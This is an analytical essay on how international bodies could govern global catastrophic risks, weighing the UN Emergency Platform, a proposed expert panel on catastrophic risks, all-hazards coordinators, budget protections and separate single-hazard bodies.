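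### The UN's Emergency Platform

António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The next year, living costs rose sharply and Russia invaded Ukraine. The Stimson Center (2024) notes that these shocks, like the pandemic, prompted calls for the UN to do more to coordinate aid.

The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) sets out how the platform would work. It would deal with any event that severely disrupts life for much of the world's population and has knock-on effects in several sectors. The seven examples are:

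- large climatic or environmental events
- pandemics
- accidents or attacks with biological agents
- breakdowns in the flow of goods, people or money
- major disruption in cyberspace
- a damaging event in outer space
- shocks that nobody has foreseen

Nuclear war is not among the seven, though it would plainly meet the definition.

The platform would be a set of protocols rather than a permanent organization. The Secretary-General would decide when to activate it, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, the affected governments and the relevant agencies. He would consider how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it involved, and whether an existing mechanism could handle it. He would then bring together governments, lenders, companies and scientists and press them for commitments, such as money or a change in policy, but he could not order them to act.

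Existing resources would fund the initial work, and UN agencies would lend experts from a roster drawn up in advance. The Secretary-General would report regularly to the General Assembly. Each activation would have a time limit, which he could extend on his own authority.

Member states kept very little of this in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. The surviving text, in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, is only an instruction to "consider approaches" to a stronger response "within existing authorities". By mid-2025 UN staff had formed an internal task team and written a short paper mapping existing mechanisms. They planned to consult member states in the last quarter of the year.

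The Pact left Guterres with roughly the powers he already had. In April 2022 he had set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without standing authority to do so, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. Standing authority would mainly have saved time at the start of the next crisis.

### A panel to assess the worst risks

*The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) proposes a permanent expert body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments. It would cover only risks that could cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilization. A longer version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggests eight such risks: nuclear weapons, biological threats, artificial intelligence, climate change,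 biodiversity loss, asteroid impacts, giant eruptions and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Volunteer experts on the panel would review published research and write reports over a five-year cycle. Every report would use the same outline to describe a hazard's severity, scope, timing and likelihood, so that governments could compare an eruption with an engineered virus. Unlike the IPCC, the panel would not have to seek consensus and could report that experts disagreed. It would recommend policies but have no power to carry them out.

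The panel would operate under the UN and answer to an assembly with one delegate from each participating country. The delegates would elect the panel's managers, approve changes of direction and endorse its reports. A policy recommendation would need the support of 90 percent of delegates, and scientific findings would need less. If all 193 UN members took part, 174 could adopt a recommendation over the objections of the other 19.

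This rule addresses the problem Lall found at organizations where a single state can block a decision. But it may not be enough, because the FAO's rules also allow majority votes and its members seldom use them.

Readers of the forum post raised a political objection. One argued that the IPCC had "failed to meaningfully shape the trajectory of climate action" even though it did most of its work when governments were keener to cooperate. This reader added that a similar panel might turn voters who distrust international experts against work on other catastrophic risks too. The post's author replied that the IPCC had not caused the polarization and had made basic climate facts harder to dispute, and cited a similar panel on biodiversity, founded in 2012, that had not divided people. The critic answered that hardly anyone in American politics cares enough about biodiversity to fight over it.

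Neither side had measured the IPCC's effect on public opinion. Still, the objection concerns a real drawback of breadth, separate from overworked staff. If one panel covered both asteroids and climate change, a government that opposed its climate reports might cut funding for all its work.

### Coordinators and regulators

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024, first published in 2019) maps the treaties, organizations and expert networks that deal with each major hazard. It finds no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

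Rhodes and Kemp suggested that a coordinator for the whole UN system could be useful if action against one risk made another worse, but they did not design a single body on catastrophic risk. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a plausible example of such a conflict, because it is meant to limit climate change but they also list it as a hazard. In their recommendation, they do not say what powers or budget the coordinator would have, or who would oversee it.

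Three other works ask governments to do more about these risks or to treat them together, neither of which requires a new organization. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library for discussions of threats to humanity's survival and found 97 mentions, 67 of them about nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson want UN members to press for action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and giant eruptions, modeled on existing work on nuclear war and asteroids. That existing work mostly deals with one hazard at a time, so their argument supports creating several new bodies as much as creating one.

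Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, argues that catastrophic threats share causes, including geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological change. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argues that policy often addresses one risk at a time and so misses measures that would help with several. A government could take an all-hazards approach within its existing ministries.

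None of these proposals would create a regulator. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its members' facilities, but it deals only with chemical weapons, under a treaty written for them. States that wanted one regulator for pathogens, warheads and emissions would have to agree on three very different sets of rules.

### The case for treating the hazards together

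A large asteroid impact, a giant eruption or a major nuclear war could each cause famine by cooling the planet and ruining harvests across the world. Rhodes and Kemp point out that the world would need to prepare for very similar effects in all three cases, and that the arrangements for each hazard largely leave this preparation to general disaster agencies. They doubt those agencies could handle it.

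A plan for feeding people after a global loss of harvests would therefore be useful whatever caused the loss. But prevention overlaps much less than preparation. Diplomats negotiate limits on warheads, astronomers track asteroids, and nobody can stop an eruption. That these hazards could all destroy harvests is a good reason for a joint food plan, but a weaker reason to make one organization responsible for every aspect of them. Exporters like those that vetoed the FAO's proposed food reserve in 1946 could oppose even a joint food plan.

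Some hazards also have no organization responsible for them. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a giant eruption occurs about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once in several hundred thousand years. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group that plans missions to deflect them, while no global organization has a mandate to manage volcanic risk and countries do not share a standard system of alert levels. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risks 2026*, the World Academy of Art and Science similarly contrasts coordinated work on asteroids with the lack of comparable arrangements for tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems.

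An all-hazards body would at least make someone responsible for eruptions, but adding a hazard to a broad mandate does not ensure that anyone works on it. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has a program on geological hazards that describes giant eruptions as a threat to humankind, but Rhodes and Kemp found no sign that it did any work on them.

They also thought that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which covers many natural hazards, concentrated on disasters below the catastrophic scale. It has since moved toward larger disasters. *Hazards with escalation potential*, a 2023 joint report by UNDRR and the International Science Council, found existing systems ill-equipped for global worst cases. The two organizations then commissioned a further review. An existing all-hazards office may therefore grow into this field without any decision to create a new body.

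UNDRR ranks near the bottom of Lall's list of donor ratings. This is only weak evidence against an all-hazards body, because a prevention agency for a single hazard would also struggle to show its successes.

Governments often ignore these risks at home too. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticize a draft New Zealand government briefing for concentrating on familiar local hazards and leaving out nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics. Delegates from governments that do not study such threats may not ask an international body to do so.

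The risks also interact. Climate change could make some other catastrophes more likely or more damaging, and a nuclear war could destroy the hospitals and supply networks that a country would need in a pandemic. Finding these connections requires looking at several hazards at once, which is a good argument for joint assessment. The argument for joint management is weaker, because a technical body could not reduce rivalry between great powers just by knowing that it raises several risks.

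### How far the earlier cases apply

The closest precedent for loss of focus is DHS, where work on terrorism crowded out preparation for floods. An international body would not answer to one government, but its staff could still come to focus on one hazard. Liu's findings suggest that if the body's leading state feared engineered viruses, the body would hire more biologists and neglect volcanoes. Nuclear war accounts for a large share of the UN mentions, which suggests that attention can become very uneven even when nobody directs it.

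The peacekeeping research does not apply well to an assessment panel. Civilian peacekeepers may depend on soldiers for transport and protection, but a volcanologist on a panel can write a report without waiting for a virologist. The research would be much more relevant to a body that sent doctors, engineers and police to the same disaster.

The IMF is a better comparison for a panel, because its country teams also write reports, sometimes on fields they barely know. Bressler and Alstott would avoid this problem by recruiting different experts for each report. But volunteers have limited time too, and according to *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the panel would probably draw on some of the same people as the IPCC.

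World Bank project ratings are of little use in assessing these proposals, because none of them would create a large lender. The WHO's experience is relevant to any body that depends on voluntary funding. Donors could fund work on the hazard they feared and leave the other hazards in the mandate without staff to work on them.

The Emergency Platform's own budget would look small because agencies would supply its staff, but it would borrow health or food experts just when their own agencies were busiest. The General Assembly does something similar when it orders new activities "within existing resources". A fair estimate of the resources the platform uses would include the work those experts left undone.

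The platform would also divide accountability. Under the United Nations brief, agencies would report to the Secretary-General on their part in the response but remain fully accountable to their own governing bodies. If an agency broke a promise, the Secretary-General could complain in public but could not cut its budget. UNAIDS has been in much the same position with the larger agencies that sponsor it.

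A panel could more easily show who wrote a bad report than that a good one prevented anything. If giant eruptions occur once in 17,000 years, the chance of one during a five-year cycle is about 0.03 percent, so a cycle without one reveals almost nothing about how well the panel did its work. A body devoted to volcanoes alone would have the same problem. Breadth might even help a little, because a panel that also covered pandemics would have its forecasts tested more often.

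### A worked illustration of two kinds of breadth

The bodies in this illustration are imaginary. Their scores use the fragmentation index from the peacekeeping research, on which a higher score means a more mixed set of tasks.

A body that only assesses risks and divides its tasks equally among five hazards scores 1 − 5 × (1/5)², or 0.8, when tasks are grouped by hazard, but 0 when they are grouped by function. A body that divides its tasks equally among four functions, such as assessment, inspection, lending and emergency response, scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75, by function.

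| Imaginary body | Score by hazard | Score by function |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses five hazards | 0.8 | 0 |
| Performs four functions for one hazard | 0 | 0.75 |
| Performs four functions for each of five hazards | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The first two bodies in the table are likely to have different problems. The assessment body needs five sets of specialists, but they can use the same forecasting methods, editors and publishing schedule. Its members may argue over which hazard deserves more attention, and its leaders may understand only one or two of the subjects, but the specialists can still work without interfering with one another.

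A single-hazard body may still have to do conflicting kinds of work. Its advisers need governments to share sensitive information, but its inspectors may use that information to accuse those governments. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, its response work would tend to draw effort away from prevention. It would also need lawyers, bankers and logistics staff, who share few methods.

Giving one body many functions therefore seems more dangerous than having it cover many hazards, but this rests on theory and a few cases. DHS had both kinds of breadth, and no study has compared the two across international organizations. The assessment body's score of 0 by function also exaggerates how similar its tasks are, since forecasting an eruption and judging the chance of nuclear war require different evidence.

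A lower score is not always an improvement. If one hazard grew to 80 percent of the assessment body's tasks and the other four shrank to 5 percent each, its score by hazard would fall from 0.8 to 0.35, and the body would look more focused because it was neglecting most of its mandate.

### One function only

Limiting a body to one function would avoid many of these conflicts. The IMF's climate work gives some support for this, since technical advice close to its existing work went much better than loan reforms that departed from it.

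Keeping to one function may be hard. The proposed panel would both assess risks and recommend policies. If it split its tasks evenly between the two, it would score 0.5 by function instead of 0. Recommendations are likely to cause more disputes than assessments, which may be why Bressler and Alstott set a higher bar for endorsing them. A panel that only assessed risks would be safer from political attack, but governments might find it easier to ignore.

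A body with only this function also could not act on its own warnings. The WHO declared an emergency early in the 2026 Ebola epidemic, and thousands of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo still died. Other organizations would have to run clinics, store food or secure laboratories, and the panel would be useful only if they acted on its warnings.

### Entry tests for new hazards

Bressler and Alstott's test for new hazards is much stricter than the IMF's test for new subjects, which excludes very little. A hazard must be able to directly cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilization. Poverty, inequality and poor education might make a catastrophe more likely, but the panel would discuss them only as background. Rhodes and Kemp treat inequality as a driver of catastrophic risk that should be mapped separately.

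Which events qualify depends heavily on how much harm a test requires. The Black Death killed about 13 percent of the world's population in the 14th century and the Second World War about 3 percent, according to the panel's proposal. It counts neither as a global catastrophe, and by its definition there may have been none in recorded history. Rhodes and Kemp use a threshold of 10 percent, or more than 800 million people today, so the Black Death would qualify but the war would not. The Emergency Platform has no numerical threshold, and the UN brief counts both COVID-19 and the 2022 rise in living costs as complex global shocks.

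A numerical threshold for deaths makes it easier for the body to refuse a new hazard, because anyone proposing one has to explain how it could kill that many people. But such a threshold is based only on potential harm, so a very unlikely event can qualify as easily as a likely one. The body would still need to rank the hazards it admitted.

Entry tests for hazards do not limit other kinds of growth. Besides task forces on the eight hazards, the panel's proposal suggests eight on general subjects such as forecasting, psychology, international cooperation and cost-benefit analysis, so half of the 16 task forces would never have to pass the test. An entry test also does not remove hazards already admitted. The IMF had not dropped any of its newer subjects by 2024, so the same test should probably apply again when a hazard comes up for review.

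### Protected budgets and expiry dates

A protected budget line reserves money for a task so that managers can't spend it on something else. Before the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the WHO's emergency unit shrank much faster than the organization's regular budget, which is a good argument for such a line. Congress protected FEMA's functions by law after Hurricane Katrina for a similar reason.

Protected budget lines risk becoming another form of earmarking. If a body with $50 million a year and five hazards to cover gave each hazard a fixed line of $10 million, managers couldn't spend more than that on any of them, even in a crisis. If it guaranteed each hazard $5 million and left the other $25 million flexible, they could spend up to $30 million on one hazard and still keep the specialists on the other four.

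Protected budget lines also don't help when states don't pay. The WHO's emergency program has had its own budget since 2016, yet Britain warned in May 2026 that the program lacked resources. Assessed contributions would make total funding more reliable, although the United States has withheld its dues from the WHO before.

Expiry dates look less promising for rare hazards. States would have to decide every few years whether to keep paying for work on volcanic eruptions, usually when none had threatened them. The mandate might therefore lose the hazards that most need a permanent place in it.

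An end date makes more sense for a response to a particular crisis. The Emergency Platform would have one, but the person who activated it could extend it without a vote. Requiring the General Assembly to approve extensions would be a stronger check, though it would cause some delay.

### Separate bodies under a small coordinator

States could instead keep one body for each hazard and add a small coordinator. The arrangements for asteroids show that this can work without a large central organization. National space agencies and research institutes do most of the technical work and share their data openly, and the UN's space office provides a permanent secretariat for the group that plans deflection missions. Rhodes and Kemp judge that these arrangements work well for detection and prevention. But asteroids are an easy subject for cooperation, because no state gains from hiding one. The work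 also depends heavily on US funding, so it could suffer badly if the United States withdrew.

Separate bodies can have unequal resources and powers, as weapons treaties show. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, the OPCW had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million a year, while the treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no system of inspections. Both had narrow mandates, so a narrow mandate did not guarantee enough money or authority.

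Coordinating bodies also have a poor record. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate environmental agreements, but it has few resources and has struggled to make them work together. UNAIDS has had similar trouble coordinating its sponsors. The heads of UN agencies already meet on a board, which was looking into joint work on foresight when Rhodes and Kemp first published their study. Another committee without money or authority would probably add little.

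Supporters of a single body object that separate bodies leave gaps and duplicate staff. The objection about gaps is persuasive, because states tend to create bodies for hazards they already fear. Giant volcanic eruptions can be left uncovered simply because nobody asks who is responsible for them. Planning for a global loss of harvests is just as easy to overlook, since specialists in nuclear weapons, asteroids and volcanoes can each regard food as someone else's job.

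Duplication is a smaller problem, at least for assessment. Suppose five separate panels each have six specialists and four support staff, or 50 people in total. Adding a six-person coordinating team would bring the total to 56. One panel with the same 30 specialists and eight shared support staff would need 38. Saving 18 posts is worthwhile, but the saving is small compared with the harm these hazards could do, and a few extra layers of management could cancel it out.

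Duplication also burdens governments. Rhodes and Kemp note that poorer states struggle to take part in a large number of international forums. A state with two diplomats for this subject could follow one assembly much more easily than five, so separate bodies may leave more of the decisions to rich countries.

A coordinator could fill some of the gaps if it had a duty to report on hazards that no other body covered and a small fund to address them. It could pay for volcano monitoring or a joint food plan without taking over work on asteroids or chemical weapons. It would need to control some of the money that the separate bodies wanted, or they could ignore it. But the more money it controlled, the more it would resemble the single body that this design is meant to avoid.
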